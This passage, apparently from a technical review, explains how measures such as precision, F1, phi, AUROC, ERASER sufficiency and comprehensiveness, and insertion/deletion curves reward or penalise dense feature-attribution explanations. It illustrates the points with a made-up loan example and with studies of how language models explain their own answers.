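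| Average over the eight models | Choosing an advisor | Rating a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of stated order with necessity | 0.349 | 0.431 |
| Correlation of stated order with sufficiency | 0.354 | 0.580 |
| An uncited feature beat the weakest cited one on necessity | 57.6% | 25.8% |
| An uncited feature beat the weakest cited one on sufficiency | 58.1% | 8.9% |

The correlations would be 1 if the models always ranked the three features correctly and about 0 if they ranked them at random. In the prompt task, averages for individual models ranged from 0.014 for Haiku 4.5 on necessity to 0.755 for Gemini 3.5 Flash on sufficiency, the lowest and highest in either task. With more reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 less often left out features that scored higher on sufficiency than the weakest one it cited. The rate fell from 76% to 40% for advisors and from 25% to 3% for prompts. Its ranking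 of the three features did not improve as steadily.

Most of the difference between the tasks in the lower half of the table probably comes from the number of alternatives. Citing three client features leaves 15 uncited, any of which might matter more than the weakest one cited. In a prompt with three or four risky passages, citing three usually leaves one or none.

The average scores are more informative about list length. In the advisor task, the features cited first, second and third had necessity scores of 0.731, 0.583 and 0.482, and the best uncited feature had 0.698. The three cited features averaged 0.584 and the three best uncited ones 0.561. This suggests that a client profile often had six or more influential features, too many for a list of three. In the prompt task, three was arguably too many, because deleting the third-cited risk changed the rating in only 22% of trials, and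 keeping it as the only risk preserved the rating in 4%.

The two scores also differed on which cited features mattered most. Across models, their average correlation ranged from 0.18 to 0.35 for advisors and from 0.38 to 0.87 for prompts. Redundancy is one possible reason. If either of two passages alone would have earned a prompt the top rating, as in the A-or-B case, both have a necessity score of 0 and a sufficiency score of 1.

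### What to put in a feature's place

An intervention has to replace a feature's old value with something. Pawar and colleagues used Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 to check how much the choice of replacement mattered. The replacement could be a "very different" value, a similar one, or a marker that the value was unknown. For a client's age or income, a "very different" value came from the opposite end of the scale. For prompts, the similar replacement was another passage with the same kind of risk.

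| Task and replacement | Necessity, cited first | Cited second | Cited third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor, very different value | 0.615 | 0.438 | 0.322 |
| Advisor, value marked unknown | 0.531 | 0.335 | 0.254 |
| Prompt, same risk in other words | 0.311 | 0.331 | 0.307 |

In the advisor task, the features ranked in the same order under both replacements, but marking the value as unknown gave lower scores throughout. If a feature counted as a mover when its score exceeded 0.5, the first-cited feature would count in both rows. The third-cited feature would count in only one row if the threshold were 0.3.

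In the last row, the new passage carried the same kind of risk as the old one, yet the rating changed in almost a third of trials, and equally often for all three cited risks. When a passage from a contrasting category replaced the first-cited risk, the rating changed in 71% of trials. So a necessity score of about 0.3 in this task can come from sensitivity to wording alone. In the main experiment, the third-cited risk scored lower than that, at 0.224. The comparison is rough, because the main experiment deleted passages and covered all eight models, but it gives some reason to doubt that the third-cited risk usually influenced the rating.

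### How large an effect counts

So far, most of the loan examples have treated features as either movers or non-movers. But effects vary in size, so the number of movers depends on how large an effect the evaluator requires. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) makes this requirement explicit by including a threshold, α, in its definitions of precision and recall.

Explanation C, the refusal letter with ten reasons, shows how much the threshold can matter. Suppose that six of the eight extra features do have an effect. Changing the loan length or the account balance would each lower the applicant's predicted risk by 20 percentage points. Changing the loan purpose, savings, employment, property, housing or number of existing credits would each lower it by 2 points. The type of job, the telephone and the ten unnamed features still have no effect.

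| Explanation | Features named | Precision at 10 points | Precision at 1 point | Recall at 10 points | Recall at 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| C | 10 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 20 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |

If only effects of at least 10 points count, two of C's ten features are causes, so its precision is 0.2. When the threshold is lowered to 1 point, eight of them count as causes and the precision rises to 0.8. But A, which was perfect at the 10-point threshold, now leaves out three quarters of the causes.

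Looking only at whether the decision flips doesn't avoid the choice, because the lender's cut-off then acts as the threshold. Suppose the lender refuses anyone with a predicted risk above 25%, and the effects are the same for every applicant:

- An applicant at 40% needs one of the two strong changes to get the loan, so C has a precision of 0.2.
- At 26%, any of the eight changes is enough, and the precision is 0.8.
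- At 70%, no single change is enough, and it is 0.

That may be the right way to count for an applicant who wants the loan, but it isn't for an auditor who wants to know which features the model uses, because the model uses the same ones in all three cases.

*Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* tries every cut-off for the explanation's weights. It doesn't need a threshold for effects because its answer key is planted, with every time point marked 0 or 1. When the key comes from measured effects, the evaluator still has to decide how large an effect must be for a feature to count as important, even if they try every cut-off for the weights. Unless they set that threshold before seeing the explanations, they can make a long list look good or bad at will.

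### Lists of a fixed length

If an explanation has to name *k* features but only *m* features really mattered, with *m* less than *k*, its precision can't exceed *m*/*k*. Asking for five causes when only three exist therefore guarantees a false discovery rate of at least 40%.

This happened in the comparison by Ellinson and colleagues, who had to set the list length for SHAP, LIME and L2X. In the dataset with the switch, they set it to five, although about half of the records have only three real causes. Even a perfect ranking would then have an average false discovery rate of about 20%. They also reported results for shorter lists:

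| Method | True positive rate, 5 features | False discovery rate, 5 features | True positive rate, 3 features | False discovery rate, 3 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 72% | 38% | 46% | 34% |
| LIME | 54% | 51% | 30% | 50% |
| L2X | 44% | 65% | 27% | 65% |

With three features listed, a perfect ranking would contain no false discoveries. SHAP's false discovery rate fell by only four points, and it lost more than a third of the real causes it had found in the longer list. Forced padding had made some false discoveries unavoidable, but these methods also ranked noise above real causes, and shortening the list did little to fix that.

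An answer key can also list features that don't matter. In the task with multiplied features in Katakam's benchmark, each class's score depends on only three or four of the 20 features, but the key lists the top six. If the key ranks features by their effect on the predicted class, as it does in the linear task, some of those six have no effect. This may partly explain why the best precision of any method was about 0.52 in that task, compared with 0.92 in the linear one.

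The models in the study by Pawar and colleagues could not give fewer than three reasons either. If a prompt had one dominant risk, a model still had to name two more reasons. If it had exactly three risks, a model could answer correctly just by listing them. Asking for *up to* three reasons would have shown whether the models gave fewer when fewer mattered.

### False movers from noise

A language model may give different answers to the same input, so its output can change by chance after an intervention. With few trials, a feature that has no effect can therefore appear to have one.

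Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity*, show how sample size affects the scoring of explanations that name a region of inputs instead of a set of features. Inputs inside a good region produce a certain output, and inputs outside it don't. The score is the share of samples from inside the region that produce the output, multiplied by the share of samples from outside that don't. With one sample on each side, the score can only be 0 or 1, and in their simulation wrong regions sometimes scored very well. With more samples, the score peaked at the right region. For example, if half the inputs inside a region produce the output and half the inputs outside don't, the score should be 0.25. With one sample per side, that region gets a perfect score in a quarter of attempts, but with ten per side, this happens about once in a million.

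The risk of mistaking an idle feature for one that mattered grows with the number of features tested. Suppose that 15 uncited features are all idle, that the output changes by chance in 5% of trials, and that each feature gets three independent trials. The probability that at least one idle feature changes the output at least once is 90%. Requiring a change in at least two of the three trials reduces it to 10%. But if chance changes occur in 30% of trials, the probability under this stricter rule is 97%. Comparing the best of 15 uncited features with the weakest of three cited ones, as in the advisor task, therefore favours the uncited features by an amount that depends on the rate of chance changes.

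Rerunning the model on the unaltered input would measure part of that rate, but it would miss changes that almost any edit would cause, such as when two advisors are nearly tied. Pawar and colleagues' three trials all used the same edited input, so repeating them averages out the model's randomness but not the effect of the replacement they chose. Varying the replacement as well would help, but it would require more queries. Testing 18 features for necessity and sufficiency, with three trials each, already takes 108 queries for a single explanation.

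## How does precision penalise a long list, and why more when real causes are few?

Once an evaluator has settled which features are movers, two questions sort every feature: did the explanation name it, and was it a mover? For explanation C, the refusal letter with ten reasons, the counts are:

| | Named | Not named | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movers | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Non-movers | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| Total | 10 | 10 | 20 |

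Precision comes from the first column (2 of 10), while recall (2 of 2) and the false positive rate (8 of 18, or 4/9) come from the rows.

### Precision and the base rate

Write *r* for recall, *f* for the false positive rate and *b* for the base rate. An input with *n* features has *bn* movers and (1 − *b*)*n* non-movers. The explanation names *rbn* of the first group and *f*(1 − *b*)*n* of the second. Precision is the first number divided by the sum of the two, and *n* cancels:

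precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

For C this is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 0.2. The reason for the low figure is easier to see as a ratio. If *k* is the number of movers divided by the number of non-movers, then

named movers / named non-movers = *k* × *r*/*f*

C named movers at 2.25 times the rate it named non-movers, so it carried some information. But non-movers outnumbered movers nine to one, so C named 2.25/9 = 1/4 as many real causes as false ones, or two for every eight.

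Scientific research has the same problem when most of the hypotheses tested are false, as Ioannidis (2005) argued in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*. In one example, a team tests 100,000 gene variants for a link with schizophrenia, and ten are actually linked. The study detects 60% of the real links and wrongly reports 5% of the other variants, so it reports about six real links and 5,000 false ones, a precision of about 0.1%.

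Precision falls faster as movers become rarer. With C's recall and false positive rate, it drops from 1 to 0.6 as the base rate falls from 1 to 0.4, then from 0.6 to 0 as the base rate falls from 0.4 to 0. Below 0.4, each percentage point drop in the base rate lowers precision by more than a point. *Prevalence Threshold and bounds in the Accuracy of Binary Classification Systems* (2021) studies this turning point, which lies at a base rate of √*f* / (√*r* + √*f*).

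### F1, and what a random list scores

An explanation that picks features at random has an expected precision of *b*, however many it picks, because each pick has a chance *b* of being a mover. Precision alone therefore can't distinguish a long random list from a short one. An explanation that names one certain cause and omits all the others also gets perfect precision.

The F1 score combines precision and recall in a harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of the two:

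F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × movers named / (features named + movers)

An explanation that names everything has precision *b* and recall 1, so its F1 is 2*b*/(1 + *b*). For explanation D, which lists all 20 columns, *b* is 0.1 and F1 is 0.18. The ordinary average of precision and recall would be 0.55.

With two movers in 20 features, an explainer that knows nothing can expect an F1 of at most 0.18, which it gets by naming all 20. Its expected F1 is 0.10 for two random picks and 0.17 for ten. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) prove in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* that expected F1 keeps rising as a random list gets longer.

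They also work out when an uncertain feature is worth adding. One more feature adds 1 to the denominator of the second formula, and adds 2 to the numerator if it is a mover. Adding it therefore raises F1, on average, if its chance of being a mover is more than half the current F1. This means F1 does penalise padding, but less strictly when the explainer is worse. An explainer whose list scores 0.9 should add only features with a chance above 45%, while one whose list scores 0.2 gains from adding any feature with a chance above 10%.

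### The phi coefficient

Phi, also called the Matthews correlation coefficient, is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no columns, here "named" and "mover". It is 1 if the named set is exactly the set of movers, and it averages 0 for random lists of any length short of the full one. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, use it to score the explanations that language models give for their own answers, and they write it in terms of *r*, *f* and *k*. The derivation starts from the four counts. With *P* movers and *N* non-movers, so that *k* = *P*/*N*:

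- movers named: *TP* = *rP*
- non-movers named: *FP* = *fN*
- movers left out: *FN* = (1 − *r*)*P*
- non-movers left out: *TN* = (1 − *f*)*N*

The standard formula for phi is

phi = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √[(*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)]

1. The numerator becomes *PN*[*r*(1 − *f*) − *f*(1 − *r*)]. The products *rf* cancel, which leaves *PN*(*r* − *f*), or *kN*²(*r* − *f*).
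2. Under the root, *TP* + *FN* is all the movers, *kN*, and *TN* + *FP* is all the non-movers, *N*.
3. The features named, *TP* + *FP*, come to *N*(*kr* + *f*), and the features left out, *TN* + *FN*, to *N*(*k*(1 − *r*) + 1 − *f*).
4. The root is therefore √*k* × *N*² × √[(*kr* + *f*)(*k*(1 − *r*) + 1 − *f*)].

Dividing the first line by the last gives

phi = √*k* (*r* − *f*) / √[(*kr* + *f*)(*k*(1 − *r*) + 1 − *f*)]

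For C, *k* is 1/9 and *r* − *f* is 5/9. Both brackets under the root also equal 5/9, so phi is √(1/9), or 0.33.

If an explanation names every mover, phi simplifies to √[(1 − *f*) × precision]. The factor 1 − *f* doesn't depend on the base rate, so the base rate affects phi only through precision, and the square root softens that effect.

Phi can't be calculated for explanation D. D leaves nothing out, so one factor under the root is zero and the formula becomes 0/0. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, treat such cases as undefined. An evaluator who drops undefined cases before averaging would drop the densest explanations.

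### The same error rates at two base rates

Suppose an explainer always names every feature that a decision depended on and 4/9 of the rest. One applicant's refusal depended on 2 of the 20 features, and another's depended on 11.

| | 2 movers in 20 | 11 movers in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Movers named | 2 of 2 | 11 of 11 |
| Non-movers named | 8 of 18 | 4 of 9 |
| Precision | 0.20 | 0.73 |
| F1 | 0.33 | 0.85 |
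| Phi | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| F1 for naming all 20 | 0.18 | 0.71 |

The explainer is equally indiscriminate in both columns, but in the second there are fewer non-movers to name by mistake and more correct entries to offset the mistakes. The last row shows that much of the 0.85 required no skill, since naming every feature would have scored 0.71.

Baygin and colleagues give a more extreme example, for a classifier that detects 80% of positive cases and raises a false alarm on 10% of negative ones. At a base rate of 0.5, its precision is 0.889, its F1 0.842 and its phi 0.704. At a base rate of 0.001, these scores fall to 0.008, 0.016 and 0.074. An explainer with the same error rates would name about 100 irrelevant words in a 1,000-word document where only one word mattered.

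These comparisons hold the false positive rate fixed. A real explainer might name fewer idle features when few features matter, but its score could still fall. *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024) examines classifiers whose false positive rate falls along with the base rate, and F1 still falls because recall falls too and negatives increasingly outnumber positives. Fixing the length of the list doesn't help either, because the list then has to include more idle features when fewer features matter.

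### One omission against eight extras

The four explanations of the invented refusal now have complete scores:

| Explanation | Precision | Recall | False positive rate | F1 | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, the two movers | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B, one mover | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| C, both movers and eight extras | 0.2 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| D, all 20 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.18 | undefined |

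B leaves out half of the real causes but still scores twice as high as C, which includes them all, because C also names eight idle features. A single omission would lower A's F1 and phi more than a single extra would. Removing one mover lowers them to B's 0.67 and 0.69, while adding one idle feature would lower them only to 0.80 and 0.79. Adding two idle features would bring A's F1 down to B's level.

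Siegel and colleagues observe that phi penalises false positives more heavily relative to false negatives when positive cases are rarer. This applies to false positive and false negative rates, not to single errors. The next table compares an explanation that names half of the movers and no non-movers with one that names every mover and half of the non-movers.

| Movers in 20 | Half of movers omitted: F1 | Phi | Half of non-movers named: F1 | Phi |
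|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| 18 | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.97 | 0.69 |

Phi is symmetrical, so leaving out causes when nearly every feature matters lowers it as much as naming irrelevant features does when almost none matter. F1 lacks this symmetry because it doesn't count the irrelevant features that an explanation correctly left out. If 18 of 20 features matter, adding the other two to the list barely lowers F1.

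The asymmetry also means that F1 depends on whether the list is meant to name the causes or the idle features. The ten features that C leaves out are all idle. As a list of what did *not* matter, they have a precision of 1, a recall of 10/18 and an F1 of 0.71, while phi is 0.33 for both lists. An evaluator who considers omissions worse than extras can use a version of F1 that gives recall more weight.

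### Measures that ignore the base rate

Recall and the false positive rate are each computed within one row of the table, so the relative size of the rows doesn't affect them or any measure built only from them. For example, the difference *r* − *f* is 5/9 for the indiscriminate explainer whether 2 or 11 features matter.

The most common measure of this kind is the area under the ROC curve, which scores a ranking instead of a fixed list. An evaluator moves the cut-off down the ranking, plots recall against the false positive rate at each step, and measures the area under the curve. This area equals the probability that a randomly chosen mover ranks above a randomly chosen non-mover. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 on average for a random one. Unlike the area under the ROC curve, the area under the precision-recall curve, often computed as *average precision*, depends on the base rate.

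*Model validation in machine learning* (2026) compares the area under the ROC curve with average precision for a classifier, using the same 100 positive cases throughout. When the share of positives drops from 50% to 5%, the area under the ROC curve stays at 0.934, while average precision falls from 0.918 to 0.463. Precision at the chosen cut-off falls from 94.4% to 47.2%.

A method can therefore have a high area under the ROC curve and still produce a very poor list. Suppose that one word in a 1,000-word review is a mover and an attribution method ranks it 101st. The mover outranks 899 of the 999 other words, so the area is 0.90. But a list long enough to include it has 101 words, only one of them a mover, so its precision is 0.01. *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (2024), which scores word attributions against words that annotators marked, also reports average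 precision because the marked words may be a small part of the text.

### Is the dependence a fault or a virtue?

Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, consider precision's dependence on the base rate a virtue. They compare two sets of 20 items, one with ten positives and one with five. In both, a classifier finds 60% of the positives and wrongly flags 40% of the negatives. Its accuracy is 0.6 both times, but precision falls from 0.6 to 0.33. Two in three flagged items in the second set are wrong, and only measures that depend on the base rate reflect this.

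*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) finds "no grounds to call AUROC misleading". AUROC (the area under the ROC curve) gives higher scores than the precision-recall measure when positives are rare because the two measure different things.

In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reject the widespread belief that rare positives are by themselves a reason to prefer precision-recall measures. They searched more than 1.5 million papers for the belief's origin and found that it is often stated without a citation or attributed to papers that don't argue for it. They show that the two areas differ in which ranking errors count most. Correcting any swap between neighbours in the ranking raises the ROC area by the same amount, but it raises the precision-recall area more if the swap is near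 the top. The choice of measure should therefore depend on the use. A loan applicant who reads only the first few reasons is hurt most by errors near the top, which favours precision-recall whatever the base rate.

They also prove that, under certain conditions, the correction that most improves the area under the precision-recall curve is in the subgroup where positives are more common. Similarly, if an evaluator pools features from many explanations, the pooled score might improve mainly through outputs with many movers, while explanations of outputs with one or two movers stay bad.

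This dependence on the base rate may be undesirable for Siegel and colleagues, because their test largely determines that rate. They insert random words into a question and check which ones change the answer. Few do, and in one combination of dataset and model, only 1.4% did. At that rate, an explanation method that mentioned every influential word and 10% of the others would have a phi of 0.33, no better than C's. Choosing the inserted words differently would have changed the method's score. Siegel and colleagues therefore also propose F-AUROC, a measure that uses only true and false positive rates.

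In other tests too, the evaluator partly chooses the base rate by deciding how large an effect has to be to count. The number of columns also matters, but only for phi. If the lender added 80 idle columns to the form and C named none of them, C's precision and F1 would not change, but its phi would rise from 0.33 to 0.43.

Whether precision's dependence on the base rate is a problem depends on how the score is used. For one applicant with one letter, the base rate is part of the situation, and precision is rightly low because most of the listed reasons are false. When the score is used to rank explainers tested on different inputs, the dependence can make the one with the easier inputs look better. Comparing explainers on the same outputs, with the same real causes, avoids this problem. But when two language models explain their own answers, the real causes are rarely the same, even on identical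 questions.

A partial remedy is to subtract what a random ranking would score. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* does this for the precision-recall area:

adjusted area = (area − *b*) / (1 − *b*)

*xaitimesynth* (2026), a software package for testing attribution methods, offers normalisation for the same purpose. The adjustment puts random rankings at about 0 and perfect ones at 1 for any base rate, but it does not equalise the scores in between. Applied to precision, it gives the indiscriminate explainer 0.11 with 2 movers in 20 and 0.41 with 11. The area averages precision over levels of recall, so it also still depends partly on the base rate. This may partly explain why, in three of the four time series datasets where the planted pattern covered 20% of the series in one class and 40% in the other, attributions scored better on the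 class with the longer pattern even after adjustment. It can't be the whole explanation, because similar gaps appeared in datasets where the patterns differed only in strength.

*Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems* (2024) offers an adjustable version of phi that ranges from ordinary phi to a form that doesn't depend on the proportion of positives.

### A different "precision"

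In some papers on explanation, "precision" has nothing to do with the share of named features that are movers. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, explain an output with a rule, such as "if the text contains *not* and *bad*, the model will call it positive". The rule's precision is the share of inputs meeting its conditions that get the same output as the original:

precision of rule *A* = probability that *f*(*z*) = *f*(*x*), for altered inputs *z* that satisfy *A*

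Here *f* is the model and *x* is the original input. For the sentence "This movie is not bad", the method keeps "not" and "bad", replaces other words with similar ones of the same part of speech, and checks how often the model still predicts "positive". The share of "positive" predictions is a sampled estimate of the feature set's sufficiency, and a rule qualifies as an anchor if this share is at least 0.95.

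A long list can have high precision in one sense and low precision in the other. Explanation D, read as a rule, fixes all 20 columns of the loan form and leaves nothing to alter, so its precision is 1 in the Anchors sense but 0.1 in the other. In the linear model with 1,000 features, where only the first is a mover, the 251-feature set that guarantees the output also has an Anchors precision of 1, but only one of its 251 features is a mover.

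Anchors precision therefore does not penalise unnecessary conditions. The method instead limits length through *coverage*, the share of inputs that meet a rule's conditions. Among the rules that reach the threshold, it selects the one with the greatest coverage. An extra condition can never increase coverage and usually reduces it. A rule that fixes all 20 columns would cover only applicants who matched the original one in every column.

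## Why do common faithfulness tests let dense explanations through?

Precision, F1 and phi all require a list of the real causes. Researchers who have no such list often use the explanation to choose which part of the input to hide, then measure how the model's output changes. These tests are good at detecting when an explanation leaves something out, but many can't detect when it names too much. On some of them, an explanation that names everything scores close to the maximum.

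### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Two widely used tests for text come from ERASER, a benchmark of seven datasets in which annotators marked the passages that support each answer. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, write *m*(*x*) for the probability that the model gives its original answer on input *x*, and *r* for the named words:

sufficiency loss = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*r* alone)

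comprehensiveness = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*x* without *r*)

A good explanation should have low sufficiency loss, because the named words alone should support the answer, and high comprehensiveness, because removing those words should greatly weaken support for the answer.

If the explanation names every word, "*r* alone" is the whole input, so the sufficiency loss is *m*(*x*) − *m*(*x*) = 0 for any model. Comprehensiveness becomes the fall in probability from the full input to an empty one, which is usually close to the largest fall possible. A shorter explanation can sometimes beat either score. A model can be more confident about part of a text than about all of it, which makes the loss negative. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, LIME's average loss was −0.154. Deleting only the words that favour an answer may also lower its probability more than deleting every word,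 because the remaining words can count against it. Still, a method that uses no information about the model can get a loss of zero by returning the whole text.

The four explanations of the invented refusal show the problem. Suppose the model gives refusal a probability of 0.9 when given both the loan length and the account balance, 0.4 when given only one of them, and 0.2 when given neither. The other 18 features have no effect.

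| Explanation | Features named | Sufficiency loss | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, the two movers | 2 | 0 | 0.7 |
| B, one mover | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C, both movers and eight extras | 10 | 0 | 0.7 |
| D, all 20 | 20 | 0 | 0.7 |

Common faithfulness tests keep or delete the features an explanation names and measure how the model's output changes. A feature the model doesn't use has no effect on the output either way, so adding it to the explanation doesn't change the score on either kind of test.

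In real models, few words have no effect at all, and extra words tend to help. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) notes that the sufficiency loss falls as the test keeps a larger fraction of the words. A similar problem arises when researchers train a model to produce masks. In *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, Formby, Wang and Smith (2026) expect that a mask generator trained only for correct classification would keep the entire image, because the classifier uses any information available to it. They therefore add a separate term that encourages sparse masks.

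DeYoung and colleagues based the two ERASER tests on 2019 work by Yu and colleagues, which, according to Brinner and Zarrieß, proposed three criteria. ERASER left out the third, compactness, which requires the named words to be few and to form connected passages. Both remaining tests check for relevant words that the explanation omits, and Subhash and colleagues accordingly classify sufficiency, one of the two, as a test for false negatives.

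*Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) defines sufficiency as Anchors defines the precision of a rule, so an explanation that highlights a whole sentence scores a perfect 1. When the score is estimated from a sample, however, an explanation earns credit only if at least one other text in the sample contains the highlighted words. On film reviews, in samples of 1,000, an explainer that highlighted every word got 0, one that always highlighted the first word got 0.48, and one that highlighted the word with the largest weight in the model got 0.71. The zero means that the sample offered no way to check the explanation, not that the explanation named words with no effect on the output. A single word that decided the output would also score 0 if it occurred only once in the sample.

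### Insertion and deletion curves

*RISE* (2018) introduced the two usual tests for images, deletion and insertion. The deletion test removes pixels, starting with those the explanation ranks as most important, and plots the model's probability for its original answer. A sharp drop, and so a small area under the curve, is good. The insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and adds pixels in the same order, so a large area is good. According to *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023), evaluators typically continue to the last pixel, though some studies stop after 3.6%, 30% or 50%.

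Both curves depend only on the order of the features. Weights of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 on three pixels produce the same curves as weights of 0.9, 0.02 and 0.01, although the first explanation presents all three pixels as important and the second only one. In the loan example, A and C both get an average deletion score of 0.21 over the 20 steps if C ranks the loan length and the account balance first, but C's score worsens to 0.49 if its eight idle features come first. The test therefore penalises idle features that rank above real causes but ignores those that rank below them. This is a problem for an applicant who gets ten reasons in no particular order, though not for someone who reads only the top of a ranking.

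Density can still affect these scores indirectly. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) argues that deletion favours sharper maps, while insertion favours spread-out ones because they add more of the secondary information early to a blank starting image. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) found that a sparser version of their method, Grad-ELLM, did better on average than the dense version in both tests on the language model Llama. They suspect that when many words have similar weights, a little noise can swap their order. The two versions were about equal on Mistral, another language model, so any such effect is probably small.

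### The heatmap that marks everything

Average Drop applies the sufficiency test to heatmaps. It multiplies the image by the map, so that regions with low weights go dark, and measures how much of its original score the model loses:

drop = 100 × max(0, original score − score on masked image) / original score

A low average over many images is good. A companion measure, Average Increase, is the percentage of images on which the masked version scores higher than the original.

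Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*, built an explanation to exploit both measures. Class activation mapping (CAM) methods make heatmaps by combining signals from inside an image classifier. The paper's Fake-CAM ignores those signals and gives every pixel a weight of 1, except the top-left one, which gets 0. The paper tested it against real methods on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The table shows results on two classifiers for Fake-CAM, Grad-CAM, which is a well-known method, and Score-CAM, the real method with the lowest Average Drop.

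| Classifier | Method | Average Drop (low is good) | Average Increase (high is good) | Deletion (low is good) | Insertion (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Fake-CAM | 0.15 | 45.51 | 32.87 | 35.70 |
| VGG-16 | Grad-CAM | 66.42 | 5.92 | 11.12 | 19.56 |
| VGG-16 | Score-CAM | 26.13 | 24.75 | 9.52 | 47.00 |
| ResNet-50 | Fake-CAM | 0.38 | 47.54 | 38.06 | 38.72 |
| ResNet-50 | Grad-CAM | 32.99 | 24.27 | 17.49 | 48.48 |
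| ResNet-50 | Score-CAM | 8.61 | 46.00 | 13.33 | 54.16 |

Fake-CAM had the lowest Average Drop on all six classifiers in the study. According to the paper, it also had the highest Average Increase on all six, but the paper's own results show Score-CAM higher on two. An Average Increase of around 45% is roughly what one would expect from an image that has hardly changed, since the classifier's score is about as likely to rise slightly as to fall slightly.

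Fake-CAM clearly scored poorly on the deletion test. The insertion test was less reliable, and on VGG-16 it scored Fake-CAM well above Grad-CAM. When the tests penalize Fake-CAM, it is because its flat map doesn't rank the pixels usefully, so they wouldn't penalize a map that covered just as much of the image but ranked the pixels well.

Coverage may also affect comparisons between real methods. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM's maps had an average weight of about 22%, and its Average Drop was 33. The other three real methods had average weights of 42% to 44% and drops of 9 to 15. Coverage doesn't explain every difference, because on VGG-16 Score-CAM beat Grad-CAM++ with sparser maps. Poppi and colleagues proposed a combined score, ADCC, which includes a penalty for coverage.

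### Soft perturbation

Cutting a text down to a few words produces something unlike the texts the model learned from, so the model's output may reveal little about how it handled the original. This puts short explanations at a particular disadvantage in a sufficiency test, since a dense one leaves the text almost intact. A gentler test uses the weights as probabilities, so a word with a weight of 0.8 has an 80% chance of staying. If the word doesn't stay, the test sets the numbers that represent it inside the model to zero. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025), which looks for gender disparities in the quality of explanations, uses the resulting soft scores alongside the original ERASER scores.

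Let *d* be the distance between the model's output probabilities on the original text and on the altered one, and *d*₀ the distance when every word is blank. Then, as Huang and Chan give the formulas,

soft sufficiency = max(0, *d*₀ − *d* after keeping words by weight) / *d*₀

soft comprehensiveness = *d* after removing words by weight / *d*₀

Higher scores are better for both soft sufficiency and soft comprehensiveness. If an explanation gives every word a weight of 1, the sufficiency test keeps the whole text and the comprehensiveness test blanks all of it, so the explanation scores 1 on both. That is the maximum for soft sufficiency, although soft comprehensiveness can go higher.

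The expected number of words kept is the sum of the weights, so a method with larger weights keeps more of the text. Huang and Chan measured how much this mattered for Llama on IMDb film reviews. Their control, "Random", gives each word a random weight.

| Method | Expected words kept | Soft sufficiency | Soft comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.013 |
| Random | 80 | 0.132 | 0.005 |
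| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.005 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 | 0.006 |
| Saliency | 21 | 0.087 | 0.006 |
| Input × Gradient | 19 | 0.086 | 0.006 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 | 0.004 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.004 |

On soft sufficiency, random weights ranked second of eight methods, and the method that kept the fewest words ranked last. The bias is much weaker on soft comprehensiveness, where random weights tied for fifth.

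The correction makes every method keep the same expected share of the text, π. It raises all of a method's weights to a power α, chosen by numerical search so that their average equals π. For example, with α = 0.5, weights of 0.81, 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01 become 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, which raises the average number of words kept from 1.16 to 1.8 without changing the words' ranking. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve.

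The correction removes the advantage of a flat, dense map. If every word has a weight of 0.99, every corrected weight is π, and the test keeps words at random. However, the correction can't change weights of exactly 0 or 1, because raising them to a positive power leaves them the same. If an explanation gives weight to only 2 of 20 features, the test can therefore never keep half of the 20.

On the IMDb reviews, random weights fell to last of nine methods on corrected sufficiency with both Llama and Mistral. Value Zeroing, previously last, came first with one model and second with the other. Grad-ELLM fell from first place to third with one and fifth with the other. It had the best average corrected comprehensiveness across five datasets with both models. However, Huang and Chan gave it some advantage by using these same scores to choose how many of the model's layers it used for each dataset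 and model.

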